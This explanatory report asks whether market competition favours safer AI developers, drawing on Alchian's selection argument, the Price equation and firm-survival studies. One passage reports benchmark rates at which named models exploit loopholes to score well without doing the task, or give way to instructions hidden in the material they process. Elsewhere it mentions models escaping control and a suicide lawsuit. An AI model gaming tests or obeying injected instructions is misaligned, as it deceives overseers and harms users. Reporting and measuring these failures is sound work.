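# Whether market competition favors safer AI developers or only more capable ones

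## Alchian's argument that markets select among firms

AI companies compete for customers and investment, and some work harder than others to prevent the harm their products might do. Does this competition help the more careful developers grow, or do customers and investors favor whoever offers the most capable model, with little regard for safety?

Economists have long compared markets with natural selection. In both, the members of a population differ, and those better suited to their surroundings become more common. The comparison is useful here because we can ask what a market rewards without first settling what managers intend. A company whose founders care deeply about safety may still lose ground to one whose founders never think about it. The modern form of the argument comes from Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950).

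### Selection, adaptation and fitness

A *trait* is a lasting feature in which firms differ, such as a pricing policy, a cost per unit, or a rule about how long to test a product before selling it. *Selection among firms* is the growth of some firms and the shrinking or exit of others, which changes the make-up of an industry even if no firm changes its traits. *Adaptation* is a change in how a firm behaves, whether by learning, by imitation or in response to rivals. A firm's *fitness* is g − ḡ, where g is the growth rate of its sales and ḡ is the growth rate of the whole market. A firm with market share s gains or loses share at the rate s(g − ḡ).

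Suppose an industry has two developers. A makes 60% of the sales and tests each new model for 100 days, while B makes 40% and tests for 20. The sales-weighted average is 68 days of testing. Over the next year A's sales grow by 10% and B's by 40%, so the market grows by 22%. Fitness is a company's growth minus the market's, which gives A −12 points and B +18. A's share falls to 54%, and the average drops to about 63 days even though neither company has changed its testing policy. This drop is due to selection. If A then responds by cutting its testing to 80 days, the average falls again, to about 52, through adaptation. The average alone would not show how much of the decline from 68 days to 52 came from sales shifting toward B and how much from A changing its policy.

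### Four premises

Alchian wrote his paper during a dispute over how firms set prices and output. Textbook economics held that a firm expands its output until the last unit brings in just what it costs to make. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead price by a rule of thumb based on full cost. In 1946 Richard Lester attacked the textbook view and Fritz Machlup defended it. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces Alchian's answer to his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded mainly by the US Air Force. Alchian tested the curves that contractors used to forecast the cost of aircraft and found an average error of 25 percent for a run of 1,000 planes. Levallois argues that this experience persuaded Alchian that uncertainty prevents both planners and managers from finding the best choice. Decades later Alchian remarked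 that Lester and Machlup had both taken irrelevant positions.

Alchian argues that under uncertainty, "maximize profit" does not tell a manager what to do, a point he takes from the economist Gerhard Tintner. Each action open to a firm has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and the spreads of different actions overlap. One action may have both a higher average result and a greater chance of a heavy loss. Alchian calls it nonsensical to ask which action is the maximum. A manager can prefer one spread to another, but cannot choose between them by picking the larger profit, because neither profit exists yet. A developer deciding whether to release a model now or test it for another three months is in this position. With hindsight, one choice will turn out to have been more profitable, and Alchian accepts "maximum profits" in that sense, but he denies that it can guide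 the decision.

If the goal of maximizing profit cannot guide firms, something else must account for the order that economists observe in markets. Alchian attributes it to selection among firms after they have acted, based on the profits they actually make: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." A firm can survive without making as much profit as it could have, as long as it makes some.

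A firm profits by being better than its actual competitors, though it may fall short of a hypothetical perfect firm. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner present wins the prize even when all the runners are loafing. Similarly, if buyers did reward careful AI developers, they could reward only the most careful of those available, and that developer might still be careless by any outside standard.

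The last premise is that the reasoning behind a firm's success does not affect its survival, so ignorant and skilful firms face the same test. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people rather than to logical, careful gatherers of facts. By "careful" he means careful in calculation, so he is not claiming that recklessness toward others is profitable. Still, his warning about luck seems to apply strongly to an industry that sells a new technology with unknown uses.

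### The travelers and the coin-tossers

Alchian shows how much selection can do by itself by imagining firms with no foresight. In his analogy, thousands of travelers leave Chicago, each on a road chosen at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can say with certainty where travelers will still be moving after a while, because everyone else will have run out of gasoline. An onlooker might call the remaining travelers wise and far-sighted, though they were lucky. If the gasoline is then moved to another road, some of the travelers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of travel changes although no traveler has changed his route.

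The example shows that an observer who knows the condition for survival can predict which types will become common, and how the mix will shift when the condition changes, without knowing what anyone is trying to do. The prediction also depends on travelers being spread across the roads, because nobody survives if nobody happens to take the road with gasoline.

Alchian's other example, borrowed from the French mathematician Émile Borel, concerns luck over time. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even with the other player. Half of all pairs stop after the second toss, but Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand years.

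Pairs can keep playing this long without any skill because the chance that a pair has not yet drawn level falls slowly. After N tosses, that chance is close to √(2/(πN)), so a hundred times as many tosses still leaves a tenth as many pairs playing. With a million pairs and about 105 million tosses each in ten years, the formula gives about 80 pairs still playing, rather than Alchian's hundred-odd, and about 8 after a thousand years. Alchian's figures are loose, but the order of magnitude is right.

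Alchian uses the coin-tossing example to answer the objection that firms which stay on top for decades must be doing something right. He argues that a firm's long survival proves nothing until we know how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. He even suggests that there may be fewer old firms than chance alone would produce. Similarly, the leading AI developers may owe their position to better models, more careful conduct, or a few early bets that happened to succeed, and their lead does not by itself show which.

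### The environment adopts, the firm adapts

Alchian distinguishes selection from adaptation with a play on words. An observer would say that plants on the sunny side of a building had *adapted* to the environment, when the environment had *adopted* them. Plants "grow" to the sunny side because the leaves that happen to catch more light grow faster, though it looks as if the plants had sought the sun.

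Alchian's economic example concerns wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully answers a questionnaire by saying he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. After a time the average firm in the industry uses less labor, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm adjusted its workforce. Interviews with managers are therefore a poor guide to where an industry is heading. Every AI developer could truthfully report that competition had not changed its safety policy, and the safety of the models people use could still rise or fall as customers moved from one developer to another.

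Alchian starts with firms that act at random, though he did not think real firms behave this way. Later in the paper, he adds two kinds of deliberate behavior.

The more important of them is imitation. A manager who cannot work out the best action can copy what successful firms have in common. Alchian uses this to explain business conventions such as customary markups, "proper" advertising budgets and orthodox accounting ratios, which he regards as codified copies of past success. Imitation also spares the manager decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong. It produces novelty too, because a firm that copies a leader slightly wrong may stumble on something better, which others then copy.

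An imitator has to guess which of the leader's features produced its success, a weakness of copying that Alchian does not dwell on. If the leading AI developer has a strong research staff and a short testing period, a rival can shorten its own tests within a month but will need years to assemble a comparable staff.

Trial and error is the other kind, and Alchian has little faith in it. It leads a firm to the best available action only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded, and only if every step toward that action improves its results. Alchian compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may not reach the top of the mound, because it may first have to go down. When the environment keeps changing, a firm cannot compare one trial with the next. Trial and error then becomes, in his words, "survival or death", and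 the successful action emerges from many firms trying different ones.

In Alchian's account, luck therefore affects both which actions firms try and which of those turn out to suit conditions that nobody foresaw. He accordingly separates the chance that a type of behavior appears from the chance that it survives once it appears, and he sees no reason to suppose that the two are closely related. This distinction matters a good deal for safety because, if few developers in a market are safe, safe developers may have tried and failed, or, equally, hardly anyone may have tried to be safe.

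Alchian ends the analogy by comparing imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. It is unclear how seriously he meant the biology. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked the analogy in 1952, he replied that his theory stood without it and that he had added it only because readers of an early draft found it helpful. Levallois thinks this reply may have been an easy way out of her criticism, and notes that Alchian later said he had simply applied well-known evolutionary theory. Levallois reads the paper as containing an evolutionary model, but one whose solution is primarily statistical and also draws on the physics of gases, where molecules move unpredictably but the pressure of the whole gas is quite predictable.

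### From survivors to profit maximizers

Alchian claimed that markets favor the relatively better firm, and other economists soon strengthened this claim. The first was his colleague Stephen Enke, who had urged him to write the paper. In 1951, Enke agreed that nobody can predict what a single firm will do in the short run. But he argued that in the long run, if firms compete actively and are not isolated monopolies, the only survivors are those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, through luck or skill (quoted in Norio Tokumaru's study of the debate, *Innovation and Organization*). He concluded that economists may therefore predict an industry's behavior as if every firm in it knew how to secure the largest possible long-run profit.

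Milton Friedman went further in his 1953 essay on method. He argued that a manager may decide by habit, by chance or in any other way, but his business prospers and gains the means to expand only when his decisions happen to match those of an informed profit maximizer. Otherwise it loses resources. On this argument, economists can treat firms as profit maximizers even if managers do not think that way. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls this the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's version much milder, because Alchian claimed only that selection leads to relatively superior outcomes.

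Levallois, by contrast, reads Alchian as concluding that an industry eventually consists of maximizing firms. The 1950 text gives some support to both readings, though Alchian claims much less than Enke and Friedman did. He writes that survival may push firms toward an optimum that none of them can know. But he warns that an economist who expects firms to converge on the action that perfect foresight would have chosen "may be pushing his luck too far", and he insists that success comes from the actions that were tried, "not from some set of perfect actions."

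Friedman allowed an exception to his rule for a firm that loses money but keeps receiving resources from outside. An AI developer whose investors carry it through years of losses fits this exception, so its investors as well as its customers decide whether it survives. The rule also depends on close competition. Mark Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that where firms have market power, one that gives up some profit to hurt its rivals more than itself can outlast firms that maximize profit.

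### What has to be passed on

Penrose and Sidney Winter were the two sharpest critics of the argument. According to Tokumaru, Penrose held that competition makes no sense among firms that want nothing, because the pursuit of profit is what drives out the unfit. She also observed that firms respond to uncertainty by acting on its causes. If firms can change their environment, an economist cannot predict which ones will survive from the environment alone, but would also need to know every later reaction. In Alchian's example, this would mean that some travelers can get the gasoline stations moved. An AI developer that lobbies over its own industry's safety rules is likewise trying to change the environment in which it competes.

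Winter took up the question of continuity in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He later wrote, in a sentence Tokumaru quotes, that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and those of the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution." Selection takes time, so if a firm's behavior changes from year to year for no lasting reason, the profits from this year's behavior go to a firm that no longer behaves that way, and the behavior does not spread.

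Alchian's examples support Winter's point, though Alchian does not remark on it. The travelers pick their roads at random but then keep to them. If each had chosen again at every crossroads, there would have been no distinct types of traveler for the availability of gasoline to select among. The coin-tossers have no lasting differences. Some pairs survive and others drop out, but the survivors are no different as tossers from those who left, so only the size of the group changes.

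Imitation, Alchian's counterpart to heredity, explains how a habit passes from one firm to another, but not why a firm keeps its habits. Winter addressed this by distinguishing a firm's *rule* of action from the action it takes. A shop that adds 20% to its average cost will charge different prices as costs change, but its rule stays the same, so the rule lasts long enough for selection to work on. He and Richard Nelson later built a theory on this distinction in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms carry forward their capabilities and decision rules, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out.

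The distinction also weakens Friedman's conclusion. In Winter's 1964 model, as Tokumaru describes it, profitable firms reinvest and grow while unprofitable ones shrink, until every remaining firm just breaks even. The survivors include firms that follow a true profit-maximizing rule and firms whose cruder rules happen to produce the right action at the going price. Competition selects firms by their actions, so only a large change in conditions that lasted long enough would separate the two groups. A poorly performing type of firm can also stay common if enough new firms of that type keep entering.

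The same holds for caution. One developer may test its models thoroughly because its customers currently insist on it, and another because it has bound itself to do so whatever customers want. While customers insist, the two look the same and the market rewards them equally. Their behavior diverges when testing becomes expensive or a rival ships first, but by then both have already received money from the market.

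### What a survivor has proved

Alchian's argument gives a criterion for which firms survive, and Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw a broader conclusion from it. They suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may hold the biases of the people inside them in check, and that the persistence of such features "argues strongly" for this. This is a fair warning to critics who see waste in every committee, and it could also be used to defend slow, cautious AI developers. But persistence is weaker evidence than Manne and Zywicki allow, because it may instead reflect luck, as among the coin-tossers, or the patience of investors, or rivals that are even worse.

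Even when a trait has clearly raised a firm's profit, that profit is only what remains after the costs the firm itself pays. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce it unless a court, regulator, insurer or angry customer turns the harm into a cost for the firm, and benefits to outsiders don't increase it unless somebody pays for them. A firm can therefore survive because of a trait that harms other people. Alchian set out to explain how economists can predict which firms survive, and he did not claim that the survivors' traits are good for society.

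A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites a point from general evolutionary theory, that disadvantageous characteristics can "hitchhike" alongside favored ones and become more common despite the harm they do. *Direct selection* means that buyers, investors or regulators respond to the trait itself. *Selection by association* means that a trait spreads only because the firms that have it also have another trait that is rewarded. Developer B, with its 20-day tests, may have grown because customers wanted new models sooner, which would be direct selection for short testing. Or it may have grown because its models were better, which would be selection by association. Likewise, a safe developer may have grown because customers valued its safety or because its models were more capable. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish these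 explanations when firms differ in both safety and capability, so one has to look for cases where they differ in only one.

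## What later research found markets to reward

Sales figures can mislead an observer about which trait customers are paying for, and a little algebra shows how. Let f be the factor by which a firm's sales multiply over a period, so that a firm growing by 10% has f = 1.1. Let f̄ be the average of these factors across the industry, weighted by market share, which is also the factor by which the whole market grows. A firm that starts the period with share s ends it with

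s′ = s f / f̄

It gains share when f is larger than f̄, which is the same condition as a positive g − ḡ.

### How differences in growth move an average

Now give every firm a score z for some trait, such as days of testing, and suppose that no firm changes its score during the period. The industry average, again weighted by share, starts at z̄ = Σ s z and ends at Σ s f z / f̄. Subtracting the first from the second gives

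z̄′ − z̄ = (Σ s f z − f̄ z̄) / f̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄

The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive when firms that score higher on the trait tend to grow faster, and negative when they tend to grow more slowly. Average testing therefore rises if developers that test more tend to grow faster, even if testing is not the reason for their growth.

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published a more general version in 1970 that added a second term for changes within each member of the population. When the members are firms, the first term, a covariance, measures selection and the second measures adaptation. In the earlier example of two developers, the first term covers the shift of sales toward B and the second covers A's switch to shorter tests.

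The next example has three developers, whose buyers care about capability and ignore safety. Each developer's growth factor is f = 1 + 0.1 × capability. The table shows two versions of the industry, identical except that B and C swap safety scores.

| Developer | Share at start | Capability | f | Share at end | Safety, version 1 | Safety, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8 | 1.8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
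| B | 30% | 10 | 2.0 | 33.3% | 8 | 2 |
| C | 20% | 5 | 1.5 | 16.7% | 2 | 8 |

The market grows by a factor of 1.8. A grows at that rate and keeps its share, while B takes share from C. Buyers behave identically in both versions. In version 1, average safety rises from 4.8 to 5.0 because B is both the most capable developer and the safest. In version 2, it falls from 4.2 to 4.0 because the safest developer is now the least capable. The covariance between growth and safety is +0.36 in version 1 and −0.36 in version 2, and dividing by 1.8 gives the changes of +0.2 and −0.2.

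### Direct selection and selection by association

Suppose that growth may depend on both traits, so that f = a + b × capability + d × safety, where b and d are the rewards for one more point of each. The covariance between growth and safety then splits in two:

Cov(f, safety) = d × Var(safety) + b × Cov(capability, safety)

The first part is direct selection for safety, which is zero when d is zero. The second is selection through safety's association with capability. In the table d is zero, so all the change in average safety comes from that association.

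Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, take this way of splitting selection from biologists, who met the problem when breeders selected animals for one characteristic and got others they did not want. They point out that the two parts can have opposite effects. Suppose buyers in version 2 value safety half as much as capability, so that d = 0.05. C now grows faster, but average safety still falls, from 4.2 to about 4.13. It would stop falling only if buyers rewarded each point of safety with about 0.083 of growth, nearly as much as the 0.1 they give for capability. A change in average safety, whether the fall here or the rise in version 1, therefore does not by itself show whether buyers care about safety.

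An analyst can try to estimate b and d by regression, which finds the values that best fit all the firms' growth at once. This doesn't work with three firms. The equation has three unknowns (a, b and d), so some set of values will almost always fit three firms exactly, whatever caused their growth. Suppose that in version 1 B also signs a distribution deal that raises its growth factor from 2.0 to 2.2. The regression then gives 0.05 for capability, half the true figure, and 0.075 for safety, which buyers in fact ignore. The fit is exact, so the analyst would see no leftover error to suggest that anything was missing.

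With more firms, lucky deals start to cancel out, and the leftover error shows how much of growth has other causes. Even a hundred firms may be too few, though. Holm and colleagues simulated populations of 100 equal-sized firms, each with three randomly drawn traits. Firms always grew faster with more of the second or third trait, but growth was fastest at a particular level of the first. Although the traits were unrelated by design, the random draws sometimes left them correlated. In a few runs, the correlations were strong enough to raise the industry's average of a trait even though firms with more of it grew more slowly, other things being equal.

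They then correlated the first trait with one of the rewarded ones, raising the correlation step by step from 0.1 to 0.9. As it grew, this misleading result became common, and the first trait's average rose because of its correlation with the rewarded trait. At the highest correlations, the rewarded trait's average still rose, but the speed of the rise no longer indicated how strongly the market rewarded it. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so comparing their growth rates cannot separate a reward for safety from a reward for capability.

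### Models in which the better firm loses

The share equation does not guarantee that a better firm has a higher f. Some mechanism must turn good performance into growth, and economists have tried to model it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews these attempts and concludes that markets select for profit maximizers in some economies but not in others.

The simplest mechanism is retained earnings. In Nelson and Winter's model, firms pay for expansion out of their own profits, so the most profitable firms drive out the others. Prices in the model are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one type of firm is always the most profitable, whatever its rivals do.

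Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) dropped the assumption that profits are predictable. In their model, a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to keep in the firm and how much to pay out as dividends. Owners who want to maximize the expected present value of their dividends let reserves build up to a certain level and withdraw anything above it. But a firm with a ceiling on its reserves will eventually have a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Dutta and Radner conclude that the rules that give a firm the best chance of long survival differ from those that maximize expected profit.

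In a simplified case, suppose a firm gains one unit of money in a good year and loses one in a bad year, 60% of years are good, and the owners withdraw anything above five units. Five bad years in a row will bankrupt the firm even if its reserves are full. The chance of that in any given five years is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the firm will eventually go bankrupt. A firm that starts with five units and never pays a dividend has an 87% chance of lasting forever, but its owners receive nothing. Selection for survival would therefore leave a market full of firms more cautious with money than their owners should want. This caution concerns only the firm's own ruin, so it would not prevent losses that fall on other people.

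Blume and Easley dropped the assumption of fixed prices in a 2002 paper. As firms grow, they change market prices, and this can change which firms are most profitable. For example, an AI developer that needs relatively few computing chips has a large advantage while chips are expensive. If its success drives out rivals that use many chips, chips become cheaper and its advantage shrinks. Blume and Easley show that if such an economy ever settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it may never settle down, because capital keeps moving between firms and changing prices. While prices are still changing, inefficient firms can drive efficient ones out of the market.

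Milton Friedman expected investors to reinforce market selection by refusing to fund bad firms. Blume and Easley agree only in the special case where investors have correct expectations and can buy a claim on every possible outcome, so that bad firms never get started. Mistaken investors may fund a bad firm, and its survival then depends on whether they keep their money. For an AI developer that spends more than it earns, selection therefore depends on whether mistaken investors lose their money soon enough to matter.

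In favorable conditions, markets reward accurate beliefs. Suppose two investors with equal wealth bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this and the other believes the figure is 80%, and each divides all their wealth between heads and tails in line with their belief. After 50 tosses with the expected 30 heads, the accurate investor has about 190 times as much money as the mistaken one. Blume and Easley report that this result extends to whole economies when investors can trade claims on every outcome, and that only patience and accuracy of belief then decide who survives. A patient investor can therefore survive with somewhat worse beliefs than an impatient one.

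The result can fail when investors cannot trade on some outcomes. Optimists may then push an asset's price so high that investors with accurate beliefs rationally spend more now and save less. Their share of total wealth then shrinks, and the optimists' share grows. Private companies seem closer to this case, because someone who thinks a privately held developer is overvalued has few ways to bet against it and can mostly just decline to invest.

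### Which factories close

Theory allows selection to go either way, so this section looks at what markets have selected for in practice. Most studies use revenue to measure productivity, which makes a firm look efficient if it merely charges high prices. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005) avoids this problem by studying eleven products that differ little between makers, including concrete, white bread, block ice and raw cane sugar. The US manufacturing censuses from 1982 to 1997 recorded both the revenue and the physical output of the plants that made them, which provided 17,669 observations, each of one plant in one census year.

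For each plant, they calculated physical productivity (units of output per unit of input). They also estimated how much buyers of each product respond to price, and used that to work out how much more or less each plant sold than its price would predict. They called this difference the plant's demand. It includes every reason besides price that people buy from one plant instead of another, and is close to what this report calls popularity.

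About 20% of the plants closed within five years. A plant was 1.0 percentage point less likely to close if its physical productivity was one standard deviation higher, and 5.0 points less likely if its demand was one standard deviation higher. When Foster and colleagues considered both traits together, the productivity figure rose to 1.2 points and the demand figure did not change. They conclude that demand was the dominant factor in survival.

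The study also shows how one trait can hide the effect of another. Plants that charged higher prices were slightly less likely to close, by 0.4 points for each standard deviation, a difference that could be due to chance. But efficient plants tended to charge less, so a plant with high prices was often inefficient. The effect of price tripled to 1.2 points when plants of equal efficiency were compared, and the effect of efficiency rose from 1.0 to 1.6 points when prices were held equal. Newly opened plants had higher physical productivity than existing ones but charged less, so studies based on revenue had understated their efficiency. A young AI developer that sets low prices to win customers might also look less efficient than it is when judged by revenue.

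Foster and colleagues found that having customers protected a plant from closing much more than producing efficiently did, but the census data do not include customers' reasons for preferring a plant. They suggest location, remaining differences in quality and local market power as possible reasons. The results do not show that product quality matters little, because the study deliberately covered products whose quality hardly varies. Among AI developers, a more capable model would itself increase demand.

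### Which firms grow

Much of the shift in market share happens among firms that stay open, not through closures. Economists measure this selection by how much of the variation in firms' growth rates is explained by their productivity or profitability relative to their industry. If the share equation holds and productivity determines f, productivity should explain most of that variation.

Productivity explains a small part of why some firms grow faster than others. Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues (2010) studied French and Italian manufacturers and found that relative productivity explained only 3 to 5% of the variation in sales growth. Stable differences between firms that the data did not identify explained much more. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, thought this method underestimated the effect of productivity because it counted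 a firm's lasting efficiency among the unidentified differences. They corrected for this in a sample of 36,144 manufacturers between 2000 and 2007, and found that in the typical industry productivity explained 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain.

Even at 19%, predicting each firm's growth from its productivity gives errors only about a tenth smaller than predicting average growth for every firm. Nearly all of the explained variation came from year-to-year changes in productivity. A firm's level of productivity, which selection is supposed to act on, explained almost nothing.

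Part of the link between growth and changes in productivity may also come from how Dosi and colleagues measured productivity, as value added per employee. If a firm fills an unexpected order with its existing staff, its sales and measured productivity both rise that year, although it has not become any better at its work. The researchers tested whether past growth leads to later productivity gains and judged that any bias would exaggerate the role of productivity. Selection on efficiency may therefore be even weaker than they estimated.

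They also studied changes in an industry's average productivity, which can rise because firms improve or because employment moves to more productive firms. In the typical industry, movement of jobs between firms accounted for 10% of the change in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany, where jobs moved slightly toward less productive firms. The rest came from changes inside firms. The researchers had expected selection to be stronger in the United States and Britain, where markets are less regulated, but found no such pattern.

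Established manufacturers are perhaps a poor comparison for AI developers, several of which are young companies. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Their data came from a survey of a representative sample, which left 863 firms after they removed those with missing data. Changes in productivity explained about 20% of the variation in the firms' growth, while productivity levels explained about 0.1% and profitability 1.4%. Alex Coad had also found in 2007 that profits had only a small effect on the later growth of French manufacturers. These findings are a problem for Nelson and Winter's model, in which profits pay for growth.

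Changes in productivity explained 20% of the variation in growth among low-technology start-ups but only 11% among high-technology ones, though there were just 152 of the latter. Dosi and colleagues suggest that a new product may matter more than efficiency in a young industry, and that outside finance may keep innovative firms going until their products reach the market. Productivity changes also explained somewhat less of the variation in industries where a few large firms made most of the sales, at 17% compared with 20% in other industries. Leading AI developers work in a concentrated, high-technology industry, so both findings suggest that efficiency matters less to their growth than it does to growth in other industries.

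Of the start-ups in the same survey that went out of business, just over half came from the least productive 40%, which is more than chance would predict, and 29% came from the most productive 40%. About 91% of the least productive fifth survived any given year. Profitability made no reliable difference to survival.

Better firms do not reliably outgrow worse ones, for several possible reasons. Holm and colleagues point out that managers differ in how much they want to expand, so a very profitable firm may choose to stay small. Growing firms may also have to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises their costs. And firms compete for capital and employees as well as customers, so a trait that helps in one of these markets may hurt in another. For example, being cautious might lose an AI developer sales but attract researchers.

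The result also depends on how researchers measure a firm's size. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, reviews earlier studies and finds that selection usually looks stronger when they use a firm's workforce than when they use its sales. The most extreme case is a study by Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, who weighted plants by hours worked and attributed 85% of the growth in labor productivity in US manufacturing between 1977 and 1982 to selection. Over longer periods, or with plants weighted by output, they generally attributed little of the growth to selection.

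Holm's own analysis of Danish firms from 1992 to 2010 suggests that the standard method underestimates selection when workers are moving from machinery-heavy industries into services, because even well-run service firms have lower output per worker. He also finds tentative evidence that selection is stronger at the bottom of the business cycle, when money is scarce. If this is right, selection may be especially weak in an industry in the middle of an investment boom. Overall, the evidence rules out markets quickly and reliably rewarding better performance, but selection could still be slow or work mainly in hard times.

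### Selection on current results

Even a strong market reward for good results might favor the wrong firms. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, point out that a firm can keep the same strategy for years while its results change greatly. They model how well selection removes less fit organizations when organizations are still learning. Since a firm's present results may be a poor guide to its future ones, the market may eliminate a firm whose strategy would have succeeded later.

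A developer that puts all its effort into improving its current product might score 6 for quality every year, while one that spends its first two years on research might score 3, 4, 9 and 10 over four years. Buyers who compare only the current year's products will leave the second developer in the first year, although its four-year average is higher. It will survive to the third year only if it has enough reserves or patient investors. The benefits of precautions against accidents are even less predictable than those of research, because the developer bears the cost when it takes the precaution and benefits only if something would otherwise have gone wrong.

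How serious this problem is depends on how quickly poor results drive firms out of a market. The start-up data suggest that this happens slowly, since most of the least productive firms survived each year. Dosi and colleagues also cite a study of French manufacturers by Flora Bellone and co-authors, who argue that markets drive out firms that perform badly year after year, while those with a temporary loss of efficiency tend to survive. Weak selection therefore has the advantage of giving slow strategies time to work, though it also keeps bad ones going for longer.

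The argument in *Myopia of Selection* depends on results that change over time. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that even in a simple model without delayed effects, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms are skilled and score 1 point, while the other 100 are unskilled and score 0. One firm in each group also has a lasting piece of luck worth 10 points, such as an early contract that nobody else can get. If the market eliminates every firm that scores less than 1, the 100 skilled firms and the one lucky unskilled firm remain, so 99% of the survivors are skilled. If fiercer competition then eliminates every firm that scores less than 10, one skilled firm and one unskilled firm remain, so the proportion of skilled firms is back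 to half, as it was at the start.

Alchian's coin-tossers had no skill, so their success revealed nothing about it. In this example skill is real and the market does reward it, but luck matters so much more at the top that it outweighs differences in skill. The effect Denrell and colleagues describe is a reason for caution about any industry in which a few firms have pulled far ahead.

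## What makes a developer safer, and who can tell

The share equation requires a score z for every firm, and the examples so far have used days of testing or an invented safety score. Real AI developers have no such score. People who call one developer safer than another may mean that it takes more precautions, that its models behave better, that it has caused less harm, or only that it has a better reputation. Buyers might reward one of these and ignore the rest.

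### Practices, behavior, harm and reputation

A developer's *practices* are the steps it takes to prevent harm, such as testing models before release, building safeguards against misuse, and giving someone the authority to stop a launch. Several developers have published policies that promise such steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists common promises, including halting development if a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready and testing models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. A company may do more or less than its policy promises.

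The *behavior* of a developer's models is what they do when people use or attack them. Testers measure it by counting how often models fail in set situations. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers 17 such tests from the startup Gray Swan. One test counts how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In another, attackers hide instructions in the material that a model is processing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, giving way within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Since one Google model did badly on the first test and another did best on the second, a buyer asking whether Google's models are safe would need to specify the model and the danger.

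*Harm*, meaning what actually happens to people, depends on scale and luck as well as care, even though it seems like the measure that matters most. Suppose developer X has 100 million users and averages one serious incident a year for every 10 million of them. Developer Y has 1 million users and averages one incident a year. X is ten times as safe per user but averages ten incidents a year, while Y has about a 37% chance of having none in a given year. The record is even less informative for rare disasters, because careful and careless developers alike will usually have had none.

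In this report, a developer's *trustworthiness* is whether it actually prevents harm and keeps its commitments, even when no one is watching. Practices, behavior and harm are evidence about trustworthiness. A developer's *safety reputation* is what outsiders believe about its trustworthiness. Customers and investors can act only on what they believe, so the market directly rewards trustworthiness only to the extent that reputation reflects it. Courts and regulators can still punish a developer with an excellent reputation once harm comes to light.

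### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

The leaders of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defined AI safety in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* as preventing AI systems from malfunctioning or being misused in harmful ways. These two kinds of prevention protect different people. A bank that uses a model to write software suffers directly if the model makes mistakes or leaks the bank's data. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital, or whether a future version might escape its developer's control. Economists call a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a sale an *externality*.

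Some developers protect business customers' data better than ordinary users' data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, reports that all nine train their models by default on what ordinary users type. Alibaba does not let users opt out. OpenAI, Google and Mistral make exceptions for business customers, who generally have lawyers to read the terms and can move large accounts elsewhere. This fits the idea that developers supply safety where buyers press for it, though business customers also pay more, which could explain the exceptions.

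Users do not always fall clearly on the buyer's side of this line. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his death. He was using the product himself, but a teenager in distress is poorly placed to compare how chatbots respond to it. Employees are also not the buyers when their firm chooses the software.

### What a buyer can observe

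In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which buyers can judge before they buy, such as the color of a dress, from *experience qualities*, which they can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities*, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use. For example, a surgeon who sells an appendix removal knows whether the appendix was diseased, but the patient feels the same later either way.

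| Kind of safety | Whom it protects | When a buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms on the use of data | Buyer | Before buying, by reading them (search) |
| Accurate answers in the buyer's own field | Buyer | After some use (experience) |
| Accurate answers outside the buyer's field | Buyer | Seldom (credence) |
| How the developer really stores data | Buyer | Only if a leak comes to light (credence) |
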